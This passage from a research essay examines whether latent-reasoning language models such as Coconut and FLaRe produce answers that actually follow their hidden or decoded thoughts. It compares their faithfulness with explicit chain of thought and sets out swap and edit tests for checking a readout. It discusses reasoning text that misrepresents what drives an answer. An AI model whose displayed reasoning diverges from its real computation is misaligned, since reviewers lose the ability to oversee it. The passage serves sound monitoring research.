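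Part of the loss is avoidable. Training each latent thought to predict the first token of the concept reached in the step it replaced raised Coconut's final responsiveness from 10% to 30%, with slightly better accuracy. This is a small version of the step targets in SIM-CoT and LOTUS, so such targets may improve responsiveness as well as readability. But 30% is far below explicit chain of thought. Writing out part of the reasoning helped more. A model that had also trained on examples from earlier stages reached 56% when it used two latent thoughts and wrote out the remaining steps, although its accuracy was 88% instead of 96%.

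The answer format also affects how much the answer depends on the latent thoughts. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one that asks for a number and one that offers two options. As training went on, replacing the thoughts with noise changed more answers on the numeric version and fewer on the two-option version. Coconut beat explicit reasoning only on the two-option version, so latent reasoning looked most competitive where answers depended least on the thoughts, as it did on ProsQA.

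FLaRe's second training stage had a similar side effect. It raised accuracy, but on twin pairs that the model could already solve, the share of answers that followed the thought fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. A developer who tests faithfulness only before the last stage of training could miss such a drop.

### Whether written reasoning meets the same standard

Defenders of latent reasoning can rightly reply that explicit chains of thought aren't fully faithful either. Aswal and colleagues cite findings that written explanations can misrepresent a model's reasons and that some written steps, including apparent moments of insight, may barely affect the answer. In Jin and colleagues' test, the explicit model also failed to follow the edits more than a quarter of the time.

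But written reasoning does much better than latent reasoning on the same test. The answer followed a swapped written chain on 97% of twin pairs, and responsiveness on ProsQA was 72.5%, more than four times Coconut's. The latent designs are therefore less faithful than written reasoning under similar conditions. These results come from small models trained on short solutions, so they don't show how faithful a current reasoning model's long chains are.

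In most latent designs, the model never uses the decoded text, so a readout adds the risk that the text is inaccurate. This is separate from the risk that the answer may not follow the latent thought. If the text is accurate for 90% of thoughts and the answer follows 90% of them, both conditions could hold for as few as 80%.

The reply is therefore a good argument against requiring a latent model to be perfectly faithful. A reasonable standard is the faithfulness of an explicit model of the same size, trained on the same problems and given the same tests.

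### An acceptance procedure for one problem

Suppose a bakery fills 6 trays with 7 rolls each and sells 12 rolls. The model answers that 30 are left, and the readout is 6 × 7 = 42, 42 − 12 = 30. A builder can test it as follows:

| Test | What to do | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Have the same model answer without thoughts, after training it to answer both ways | It still answers 30 |
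| Matched control | Read a model trained on the same solutions, with fixed vectors instead of fed-back thoughts | Its readout also shows 42 |
| Twin swap | Insert the thought from a twin with 8 trays, where 56 − 12 = 44 | The answer stays 30, or the text shows 44 and the answer is something else |
| Same-value swap | Insert the thought from a differently worded problem with the same two equations | The answer is no longer 30 |
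| Text edit | Change the readout to 6 × 7 = 45, 45 − 12 = 33, turn it back into a thought and insert it | The answer isn't 33 |

A model that fails the removal test didn't need its thoughts for this problem, although it may still use them when they are there. Failing the matched control means only that the builder can't attribute the readable 42 to the feedback. The same-value swap tests whether the decoded text omits something that affects the answer. It does if two thoughts decode to the same equations but lead to different answers.

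The text edit is the most direct test because it changes what the reviewer reads. It requires an encoder, which FLaRe has. The builder should first encode the unedited text and check that the answer is still 30, because otherwise a failure might be caused by the encoder. Without an encoder, the builder can use Cywinski and colleagues' method and average the thoughts from problems whose first result is 45. The edited equation is false, so a model that recalculates 6 × 7 from the question will still answer 30. Although recalculating is sensible, it counts as a failure here because a reviewer could then see a wrong step in the text that had no effect on the answer.

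One problem can pass by luck, so the builder should repeat the swaps and edits on a few hundred problems, using only twins that the model solves. With 400 pairs, a follow rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The explicit comparison model should receive its own written solution to each twin, because giving it the reference solution, as in the published test, inflates its score. The builder should also report how many pairs the model couldn't solve, since the test can't assess the readout on those.
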